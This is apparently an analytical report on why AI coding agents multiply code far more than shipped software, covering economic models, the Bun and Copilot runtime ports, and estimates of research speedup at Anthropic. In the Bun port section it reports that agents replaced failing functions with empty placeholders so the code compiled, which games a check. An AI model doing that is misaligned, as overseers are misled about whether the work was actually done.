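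Software development suits chaining unusually well up to the pull request, because writing code, running tests and opening a pull request are consecutive steps that an autonomous agent can complete before anyone looks at the result. This may be why those agents increased pull requests so much more than commits. Claude Code's effect also rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, as we would expect if the new model was reliable enough for longer chains. But an ordinary improvement in coding could also have caused that rise, and the GitHub data don't include how often developers checked the agent's work.

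The model assumes that checking takes the same time however long the chain is, but in practice larger changes are harder to review. If checking four steps takes twice as long as checking one, a chain with an 80% success rate per step takes the developer 146 minutes instead of 73, hardly better than checking every step. The model also assumes that people notice every failure, but tired reviewers miss some.

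Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested their theory across many occupations, using lists of job tasks and data on which of those tasks people give to Claude. The tasks AI performed tended to be next to each other in the workflow. Among jobs with the same share of tasks suited to AI, those where the suitable tasks were scattered used AI for fewer of them. The researchers used a GPT model to put each job's tasks in order, and they measured AI use, not its effect on output. The results support the idea that neighbouring tasks matter, but they don't show how much of the gap between code written and software shipped is due to chaining.

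### Checking the models against what happened to review

The models make different predictions about review, which helps in choosing between them.

| Model | Human review per change | Quality of finished software | Gain from automating the last human step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removes the ceiling, which is 10 times if that step takes 10% of the work |
| Weak links | Falls, because total effort is fixed and there are more changes | Not separate from quantity | Removes the ceiling, which is 1.59 times if every earlier stage is unlimited |
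| O-ring with focus | Rises, because people have more time for it | Rises, unless AI does its own tasks badly | Frees the firm from needing the worker |
| Chaining | One check for each attempt at a chain | Unchanged, because people reject failed attempts | Joins the automated steps on either side into one chain |

Chen and Stratton's companies seem to fit Amdahl's law best. Review labour grew only slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. The companies seem to have kept human review per change roughly constant by moving people from coding to review.

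The company that ordered its engineers to double their output looks more like the weak-link model, because each reviewer had twice as many pull requests and commented on a much smaller share of them. The companies Chen and Stratton studied used similar tools, so how much review each change gets seems to depend on what managers reward as well as on the technology. A model that fixes human effort in advance can't explain how much review a company chooses to do.

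There is little sign of the focus mechanism. If developers were using their saved time to improve the software, we might expect fewer bugs, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports. Reviewers were sending more code back, and may have been working harder just to maintain quality. The mechanism could still be improving software in ways that bug counts don't measure, such as better design.

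Quality hasn't collapsed either, although in the O-ring model it could if agents did several tasks badly. Developers at the company with the doubling order didn't revert a larger share of changes, even though review was much thinner.

No single model explains the whole gap. For companies, the best explanation is probably Amdahl's law, adjusted because teams write more code for each ticket they finish and agents' code may need somewhat more checking. The weak-link model better describes how gains shrink on GitHub, but forecasts shouldn't rely much on its estimate of σ. The O-ring and chaining models are most useful for thinking about which step to automate next.

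All the models imply that automating the last human step would help far more than making coding even faster. Nobody has tested this directly, because no company in these studies has removed every human step. Meta's RADAR system comes closest, since it can merge some low-risk changes without waiting for a person. This connects the agent's work before the pull request directly to the automated testing and deployment after it.

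But most software still needs human work after review. In Microsoft's 2024 survey, coding new features, debugging and code review together took only about a quarter of developers' week. By Amdahl's law, a team that spent no time on any of the three would finish only about a third more work.

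## When does faster coding produce software in proportion?

In a few projects, agents have sped up the whole job, not just the coding. The clearest examples are ports, in which developers rewrite a program in another language without changing its behaviour. The old program already defines what the new one should do, and a computer can check whether the new one does it.

### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory management mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 while supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Anthropic, which makes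 Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three files before translating all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes in it. Agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and kept fixing the code until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions.

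The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it. Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the original.

The team merged the port into the main code on May 14, but the first stable release came 98 days later, on August 20, according to Bun (2026). In between, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, the Zig code carried out a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a program runs on itself. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step ran only in the builds developers use for debugging.

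Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. If their version had then needed the same 98 days before release, the project would have taken 463 days instead of 109. So coding became about 33 times as fast, but the whole project became only about four times as fast. The release also contained new features and many other fixes, so the port alone might have been ready sooner. Claude Code had already been using the port since June 17, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of Rust files inside the program.

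### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub rebuilt its Copilot runtime, the software that manages an agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The project took 14.5 weeks, cost about $120,000 in AI usage and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026). One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work, while teammates reviewed it and built the connections to other programs.

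Toub replaced the old TypeScript code piece by piece, rather than all at once as Sumner had. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept shipping releases. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, and no human read all of the new code.

*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the port would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the 14.5-week port was about four to seven times as fast in calendar time, and the rest of the team kept adding features throughout. Unlike Sumner's 11 days, the 14.5 weeks include much of the reviewing and merging. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime is 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast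 when it runs inside another program. As of October, users had to turn on the faster mode themselves.

Both time savings depend on the engineers' own guesses about how long the work would have taken by hand, and both engineers were describing their employers' AI products.

### How much is a port worth?

A port can produce a million lines of code without adding a feature. Sumner says Bun would never have spent a year on a port, so the labour saved overstates the value, as it does for METR's "Cadillac tasks". Bun's users still benefited. Several common workloads ran 2% to 5% faster, and memory use at the end of a test that built the same project 2,000 times fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB.

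Other rewrites help only the programmer. In *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business* (2026), Babushka describes moving an employer's application to a more familiar framework, after which it did the same job for the same users at the same speed. Agents make this kind of project much easier to justify. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, as well as the two described here.

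Release counts have the opposite problem, because they can understate output. The Bun port involved 6,778 commits but reached most users in one release, so by this measure it would look like an enormous amount of code for almost no output.

### A product built with agents from the start

A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, used AI agents from the first commit to build its Grace platform. Over ten months, the team opened 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822, or 81%. The platform has been in production since November 2025. These figures come from an article by the editor-in-chief of AAIF, an industry group for AI agents, promoting a conference where one of the company's engineers was due to speak.

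The numbers show that agents can build a new product that a company will use. They don't show that finished work kept up with code, because the article doesn't give the team's size, the features it delivered or how many people use them. Eight developers would have matched Grace's total at the pace reached by April 2026 at the company with the doubling order.

The team puts each change through a ten-stage review by several agents. Its principal engineer, Austin Brown, says an engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the code well enough to fix it in the middle of the night. He calls this lack of understanding "comprehension debt". Any trouble it causes will come later, when somebody has to change or repair the code.

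### What do the successful projects have in common?

Faster coding may increase the amount of finished software more when an old program or a set of tests defines what the new code should do, one person can make the decisions, and a machine can check the result.

| Project | What defined correct behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | The old program and over a million automatic checks | Merged in 11 days, released after another 98 |
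| Copilot runtime port | The old program and automated tests | Finished in 14.5 weeks while releases continued |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | Output identical to the old version's, byte for byte | About 25,000 lines in two weeks, with no known regressions |
| Grace | The team's own plans | In production, but with no published measure of finished work |
| Craft suite | Commercial programs that it tries to imitate | 2.6 million lines in 12 days, but the median program was only half ready |

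The developer who ported part of Ladybird steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts, according to a passage Willison quotes. Craft's developers also have existing programs to copy, but they can't run Photoshop's private tests on their own version. So an existing program to copy probably helps much less when developers can't thoroughly compare their version with it.

Bun's everyday development contrasts usefully with the port because the project, the person in charge and the main tests were the same. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests just before the August release. Sumner himself said most new ones came from Claude. Some of the 5,000 may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, so the number doesn't measure how much useful work was waiting. Agents could finish the port quickly because "the same as before" was a complete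 instruction. With a bug fix or a new feature, someone has to decide whether and how Bun should change.

Microsoft's experience with everyday changes partly supports the explanation. For ten months, it tried GitHub's autonomous agent on the code behind .NET, its platform for building programs. The agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. The agent succeeded on 84.7% of tasks that involved cleaning up or removing code, which should usually leave the program's behavior unchanged. Its success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper instructions for setting up the project, though better models may have contributed.

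But the agent did worst on performance work, where it succeeded only 54.5% of the time. A computer can measure speed, and a faster program should otherwise behave as before, so if the explanation is right, the agent should have done well here. Perhaps a timing test isn't enough to judge a change. The change may make the program faster on large files but slower on small ones, and someone has to decide whether that's worthwhile. The trial also began in May 2025, when agents were much weaker.

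There's little evidence about the effect of having one decision-maker. Each port had a clear leader, but ports leave few decisions to make, so we can't tell how much the leader mattered. Sumner could decide when to release Bun 1.4 and still missed several announced dates, starting with July 7.

### When having the old program isn't enough

In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its web browser from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make. Babushka explains that starting again is risky because old code contains fixes for problems nobody remembers, and a team that throws the code away will meet those problems again.

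Sumner avoided much of this risk by translating the old code closely instead of redesigning it. This method keeps old mistakes as well as old fixes, and the agents copied at least one error from the Zig version that later caused crashes. Piirainen quotes Andrew Kelley calling Bun's original code "hacks on top of hacks", most of which a faithful port would preserve. Kelley created Zig and has an obvious interest in the matter.

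Code and tests also may not describe everything that matters. As Osmani points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), people and other systems depend on behaviour that isn't recorded in an old program's code. For example, an accounting system might rely on an invoicing program's odd way of rounding totals, and a port that changed the rounding could pass every test and still corrupt the accounts. To catch such differences, Turner (2026), in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents*, describes a Claude Code plug-in that runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and adds deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them, though it can't reveal differences on inputs that haven't been tried.

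Bun's success may be hard for banks and governments to copy, because Sumner had an unusually thorough set of tests and had created the program himself. He roughly matched a goal Microsoft once advertised, "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher van Deursen called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could use AI to modernise huge old systems within months.

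A port can also work without bringing the expected benefit. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* describes a Rust version of the software that runs OCaml programs. Its developer thinks the first version is probably slightly less safe than the C original, because the runtime has to handle memory in ways Rust can't check.

Teams seldom write about ports they abandon, so we can't use these examples to estimate how often agents fail. The examples suggest that the first and third conditions matter, because a description of the right behaviour helps most when a machine can test against it. Little of a typical team's work is likely to meet both conditions as fully as these examples do. If a tenth of the work did and agents made that tenth instantaneous, the team would finish only 11% more work in the same time, by Amdahl's law.

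### Electric motors and computers

Companies may be able to get more from agents by changing how they work, but reorganising takes time. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with the spread of electric power. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and didn't reach about half until around 1920.

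At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts and belts. They gained more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1920s. Productivity gains from computers were also delayed. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, then slowed again about a decade later.

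A company that gives its developers agents but keeps the same tickets, reviews and approvals resembles a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts. In the Bun port, by contrast, agents checked each piece of code and one person improved the process that produced it. Changing review rules is much faster than rebuilding a factory, so any delay should be shorter than it was for electricity.

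But the comparison doesn't show that a large gain is coming. David knew that electricity had eventually raised productivity, and people rarely draw lessons from technologies that never did. Some decisions about what to build may also take just as long no matter how a company organises them.

### How to tell a delay from a lasting limit

Suppose two similar firms adopted agents a year apart and now use the same models. If firms need time to reorganise, the earlier adopter should finish more tickets per pull request than the later one, relative to each firm's record before AI. If both have levelled off at the same ratio, a lasting limit is more likely. Comparing the firms in the same month avoids mistaking the effect of a better model for a benefit of experience. Chen and Stratton's data could support a test like this, although early adopters may also be better at reorganising.

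New companies offer another comparison, since they have no old process to replace. If teams that started with agents finish far more per engineer than older companies making similar products, the older companies probably have room to catch up. Grace would be a good candidate for this comparison if its team published its size and what it delivered.

An experiment would be more convincing. A company could randomly choose some teams to spend a month improving their tests, then let those teams merge low-risk changes without human approval. If they finished more work over the next six months without more failures, the old process had been slowing them down. If they merged more pull requests but didn't finish more work, something else would be limiting them, perhaps deciding what to build.

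The evidence so far is mixed on whether the shortfall in shipped software is a delay or a lasting limit. The effect of agents on GitHub releases may still have been growing at week 30, which would fit a delay. But the gap between unfinished branches and main branches in CircleCI's data kept widening, which fits a lasting limit better.

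## What does eight times more code at an AI lab say about the speed of its research?

A delay in turning code into finished work matters more at companies that use AI to build better AI, because each gain there speeds up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research sped up nearly as much, AI could soon improve far faster than it does now. But if Anthropic resembles the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, where finished tickets rose by about 14%, the eightfold figure is much less important.

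### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic compares its new figure for code per person with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024, so any of those years gives the same baseline. It began climbing in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline and make the multiple smaller. Kwa, who also estimated how wordy AI code is, uses 2021–2024 as the baseline and gives multiples of 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026 and 8 for the second.

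The figure is total merged code divided by the number of people who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. Anthropic describes it as the output of "the typical engineer", but a few people running many agents could account for a lot of the code. The count also includes code for Anthropic's commercial products and probably misses many throwaway scripts that researchers write for experiments.

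Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If it wrote exactly 80%, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much code per person as Anthropic's staff used to merge in total. The staff surely aren't writing more code by hand than before. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

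Anthropic itself calls eight times "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's total useful output. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version, a Cobb-Douglas model, uplift is M^β, where M is the growth in code and β is the share of a researcher's time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

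This assumes that AI helps only with coding. If it also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the uplift would be 3.22.

The simple formula sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. Kwa also tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most valuable research:

| σ between code and other work | Speedup in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
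|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because the amount of code already reflects how people chose to spend their time. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding once it gets fast. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time they used to spend, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. They can spend the hours they save on other research. When σ is high, researchers spend more of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup explains the same amount of code, but they benefit from that speedup for more hours.

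When σ = 2 and coding speeds up by a factor of g, Kwa's equations reduce to an uplift of (g + 1)/2 and a growth in code of g² divided by that uplift. A speedup of 4.83 therefore gives an uplift of 2.91 and about eight times more code (4.83² / 2.91 ≈ 8).

Kwa points out that the two effects cancel almost exactly only when code has grown by a factor of about e², or 7.4, so σ matters so little here partly by luck. If code grew twentyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.4 with σ = 0.5 and 6.0 with σ = 2.

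#### Why Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions (a σ of zero), and coding took half of researchers' time, they could never use more than twice as much code, however fast they wrote it. Eight times as much code therefore means that σ is above zero. Kwa also thinks it implausible that coding has become more than 23 times as fast, or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it. If so, σ is at least 0.5, higher than the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the GitHub data.

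This inference is less secure than the uplift estimate, because it assumes the extra lines are as useful as the old ones. Dividing by Kwa's rough wordiness factor of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and coding would then need to be only about 20 times as fast for σ to be 0.3. People may also write code because it's fun or because the agent makes it easy, in which case the amount they write is weak evidence of its usefulness.

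### How much are the extra lines worth?

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Someone can let an agent write a chart-drawing script unsupervised, but has to check every line of a change to a large training run. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, neither of which can easily replace the other.

Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For them to produce eight times as many lines, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding 22.6 times and high-stakes coding 2.8 times, if the second number is the cube root of the first, as Kwa assumes. Researchers would end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code, together worth about 6 times as much as the old code. The uplift would be 2.49 instead of 2.83. It would be 2.33 if low-stakes code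 had taken 90% of earlier coding time, and 2.66 if it had taken 30%.

With the discount for wordiness, the range falls to 1.84–2.08. Kwa doubts the true discount is much larger than a factor of two, because AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in 2025 that AI wrote roughly half of Anthropic's merged lines, which is broadly consistent with this.

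Kwa's argument works better against wordiness than against low-value work, which could keep growing as agents improve. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI. They no doubt helped customers, but they probably didn't bring the next model much closer.

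Nate Rush of METR, in comments on a draft of Kwa's analysis, agreed that an uplift of two was plausible but thought Kwa was relying too heavily on one number. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. With that figure, Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

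Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had similar doubts before the figure existed. In a passage that a reader quoted on Redwood Research's blog in 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain, since engineers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, but high-quality code can still be unimportant.

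The assumption that coding took half of a researcher's time matters about as much. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of the answers people gave. In Microsoft's 2024 survey, coding, debugging and code review together took a quarter of respondents' time. If coding took that share of a researcher's time, eight times as much code would give an uplift of only 1.7. Even if every line is as valuable as before, the uplift exceeds two only if coding took more than a third of the time. Half is believable for AI researchers, who run their experiments by writing code, but nobody has published records of how they spent their time.

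Kwa's central guess after weighing these problems is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. A figure closer to two seems safer, because the discounts for wordiness and low-value work can apply together.

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Making every researcher twice as fast speeds up AI progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt that estimates the pace of progress by multiplying labour^0.55 by compute^0.45. With the same amount of compute, an uplift of 2.83 gives an AI R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55, which means progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5.

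Anthropic expects faster researchers to speed up overall progress by much less. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a survey in which technical staff estimated their productivity gain at around four times on average. Anthropic estimated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If that means an uplift of about 40, the exponent on labour is about 0.19 instead of 0.55.

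| Researcher uplift | AI R&D speedup with Greenblatt's exponent (0.55) | AI R&D speedup with the exponent implied by Anthropic (0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

By Greenblatt's rule, a real fourfold gain would already have more than doubled the pace of progress. So either the staff overestimated their gains, or labour matters less than Greenblatt thinks, or both.

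The 0.19 was inferred from two approximate statements, and the true exponent may not be constant. The first doubling of researchers' speed might help a lot, while later ones might help less because everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate. It knows far more about its own research than outsiders do, but it has a stake in the answer, because a doubling caused by AI would cross a risk threshold in its safety policy.

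These speedups leave out growth in compute. Kwa says AI companies' compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. A company's progress could therefore be much faster than before even if AI's help alone had not doubled it. In Kwa's example, eight times as much compute and an uplift of 3.5 together make progress 5.1 times as fast.

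### What Anthropic reports about its own speed

Anthropic has repeatedly denied that AI has doubled the pace of its progress, but its more recent statements are less confident.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| April | AI makes overall progress less than twice as fast |
| June | AI gives a meaningful acceleration, but "well short of" a sustained doubling |
| August | Research is significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast, with early signs of acceleration |
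| September | Still no sustained doubling, though very recent acceleration would be hard to detect |

The June assessment comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which adds that the gains are mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the August assessment, and the September one comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1.

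Kwa's figure of 1.77 hardly fits Anthropic's description of the speedup as well short of two. But if wordiness reduces the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08, Greenblatt's rule gives a speedup of 1.4 to 1.5, which does fit. So the eightfold rise in code doesn't contradict Anthropic's denials.

Anthropic also tries to measure progress directly, by combining its models' scores on many tests into one index and tracking how fast it rises. In April, the index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the faster period. Although that range includes a doubling, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the key advances without much help from AI. After a jump at Mythos Preview, the index rose at roughly its old rate through Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

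The index is better evidence about research speed than any count of code, because it measures the models the research produced. But it lags behind. Older, weaker models helped build Mythos Preview, so the April index couldn't show how Mythos Preview itself would affect research. Anthropic also looked into early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview and found that the discoveries were smaller than first reported. In some cases, the model had competently carried out an approach that a person had specified.

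The tools have improved since Kwa's analysis. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff heavily use Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic tests models on diagnosing problems that its engineers once solved, and thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Better scores make it more likely that the uplift is rising, but they don't measure how large it is.

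### Why does GitHub look so different?

Interactive agents increased lines of code on GitHub by a factor of 8.4, about the same as at Anthropic, but increased releases by a factor of only 1.2. Assuming coding is half of the work, Kwa's formula would have predicted a 2.9-fold increase in releases.

The two eightfold rises are calculated differently. The GitHub figure averages individual developers' percentage gains, so the least active developers pull it up, while Anthropic's is based on total output. An eightfold rise in total code per person is therefore a much bigger change than anything Demirer and colleagues observed, and it also comes from stronger models.

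Another difference between the models is that Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers move time between coding and other work. The table shows how much this matters when code grows eightfold and coding used to take half of people's time.

| σ | Uplift if other work stays the same | Uplift if researchers reallocate their time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.47 |
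| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 3.66 | 2.91 |

So Kwa's result changes little with σ only if researchers reallocate their time well. With a σ of 0.25 and no reallocation, eight times as much code would make research only 26% more productive, which is close to the GitHub result for releases.

Anthropic's staff have probably reallocated some of their time, since the company says its engineers now direct and review Claude instead of typing. But it also says that human review has become a bottleneck and that employees now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If the hours people save on typing go into checking Claude's code, they don't add to the rest of the research. In that case, Kwa's calculation is still right if checking counts as coding time, but coding has sped up less than it seems.

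Finally, a release is a poor measure of research value. A researcher may write code for twenty experiments, learn that nineteen ideas don't work, and put the twentieth into the next model. A count of releases would miss most of the benefit of running those experiments faster. But a release at least contains something its developers wanted to publish, while Kwa's formula can assign value to code that nobody needed.

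Another way to compare the two is to calculate how much finished work rose for a given rise in code, and apply the same relationship to Anthropic:

| Source | Growth in lines | Growth in finished work | Implied exponent | Uplift from eight times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, average developer | 8.4 times | 1.20 times (releases) | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| GitHub, fifth tenth of developers | 3.2 times | 1.35 times (releases) | 0.26 | 1.7 |
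| Chen and Stratton's companies, November version | 1.44 times | 1.14 times (tickets) | 0.35 | 2.1 |

These exponents correspond to β, which Kwa sets to 0.5, and they already include the effects of wordiness, low-value code and delays in review. All three give a lower uplift than 2.83. The companies are the most relevant comparison because their figures, like Anthropic's, cover everyone at a firm and not just those who adopted agents. But their ticket estimate is so uncertain that the uplift could be anywhere from 1 to 3.9, and going from a 44% rise in code to a 700% one is a large extrapolation. The GitHub developers in the middle row also aren't the same people in both columns.

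### Which assumption matters most?

With Kwa's simplest assumptions and Greenblatt's rule, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Varying σ from 0.5 to 2 only moves that figure between 1.74 and 1.80. If the real increase in code is 2.5-fold rather than eightfold, as Rush suggested, the speedup falls to 1.29. If Anthropic is right about how little labour matters, it falls to 1.22, and if both are right, it falls to 1.09.

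For how much a researcher gets done, the most important assumption is that the new code is as valuable as the old. For the pace of AI progress, it is the exponent on labour. Anthropic could test both with data that it already has or could easily collect:

- Calendars and activity logs could show how much time researchers spent coding before agents and how much they spend now, which would replace Kwa's guess about β and narrow down σ.
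- Anthropic could separate research code from product code and see which grew eightfold. It could also have an AI strip every unnecessary line from samples of code from 2024 and 2026, to measure how much wordier the code has become.
- Past projects could show how much faster researchers made progress when they got more compute and when they got more colleagues, which would help estimate the exponent.

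A larger survey would help less than other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and recommended a bigger survey sample and more detailed answer choices. It also asked for evidence other than surveys, and later told Anthropic it suspected that staff had overestimated the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview.

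An experiment would be more convincing. When Anthropic has a new model ready for internal use, it could give a random half of its research teams access a month before the others, with the same compute budget for every team. It could then compare how much each team improved the training of a small model, instead of how much code each team merged. Wordy code and staff optimism couldn't inflate that result. But the experiment would measure only the new model's benefit over the previous one, and a month may be too short for some research.

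## Will AI research meet the same limits as software companies?

AI research also depends on code, but what happens after the code is written is different. A software company has to review the code, release it and find people who want it. A research team uses the code to run an experiment, looks at the result and often throws the code away. Some of the limits on software companies therefore matter less in research, but others, especially waiting for computing power, matter more.

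| Stage | Software company | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | Find out what customers want | Choose a problem, then an experiment |
| Writing code | Code may have to last for years | Many scripts run only once |
| Checking | Colleagues review each change | A score often shows whether an idea worked |
| Running | Usually cheap | Needs scarce chips, for hours or weeks |
| Finishing | A release that people choose to use | A method that improves the next model |

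Suppose a researcher has an idea for filtering out bad training data. Writing the filter takes eight hours, and training two small models to compare the results takes 24. If an agent writes the filter instantly, the test takes 24 hours instead of 32. The researcher could test ten filters at once, but only with enough chips to train the models.

The last stage looks more like ordinary software development. A method that worked in a small test has to work with everything else in a large training run, where a mistake can be very expensive. These runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

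### Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

Experiments use most of the compute in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

If compute and research labour are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, a shortage of compute limits how much extra labour can achieve. If they are substitutes, with σ above 1, more labour can make up for the shortage, for example by designing better experiments or working out the answer without running one.

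The table applies the weak-link formula to research, using Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. It shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied labour but compute stayed the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 12.6 times | No limit |
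| 2 | 4.8 times | 35 times | No limit |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. When they counted all research compute equally, compute and labour looked like substitutes, because companies bought much more compute per researcher as it got cheaper. But when they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, the two looked like complements.

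The adjustment matters because an experiment on a tiny model may not show what works on a huge one. Suppose a lab's compute grows 3.3 times a year, the same rate as the world's total AI computing capacity. Each year, it can then run 3.3 times as many experiments of a fixed size as the year before. But the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year. If experiments have to grow at the same rate, the lab can run roughly a fifth to a third fewer each year.

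Nobody knows how large experiments need to be. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They suggest an experiment that would randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get.

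Some methods are also useful mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the made-up example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but large ones four times as efficient. Some past gains credited to better methods may therefore have depended on growth in compute, and future gains could be smaller if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for very rapid progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their methods' gains every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much.

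### When would faster research keep speeding itself up?

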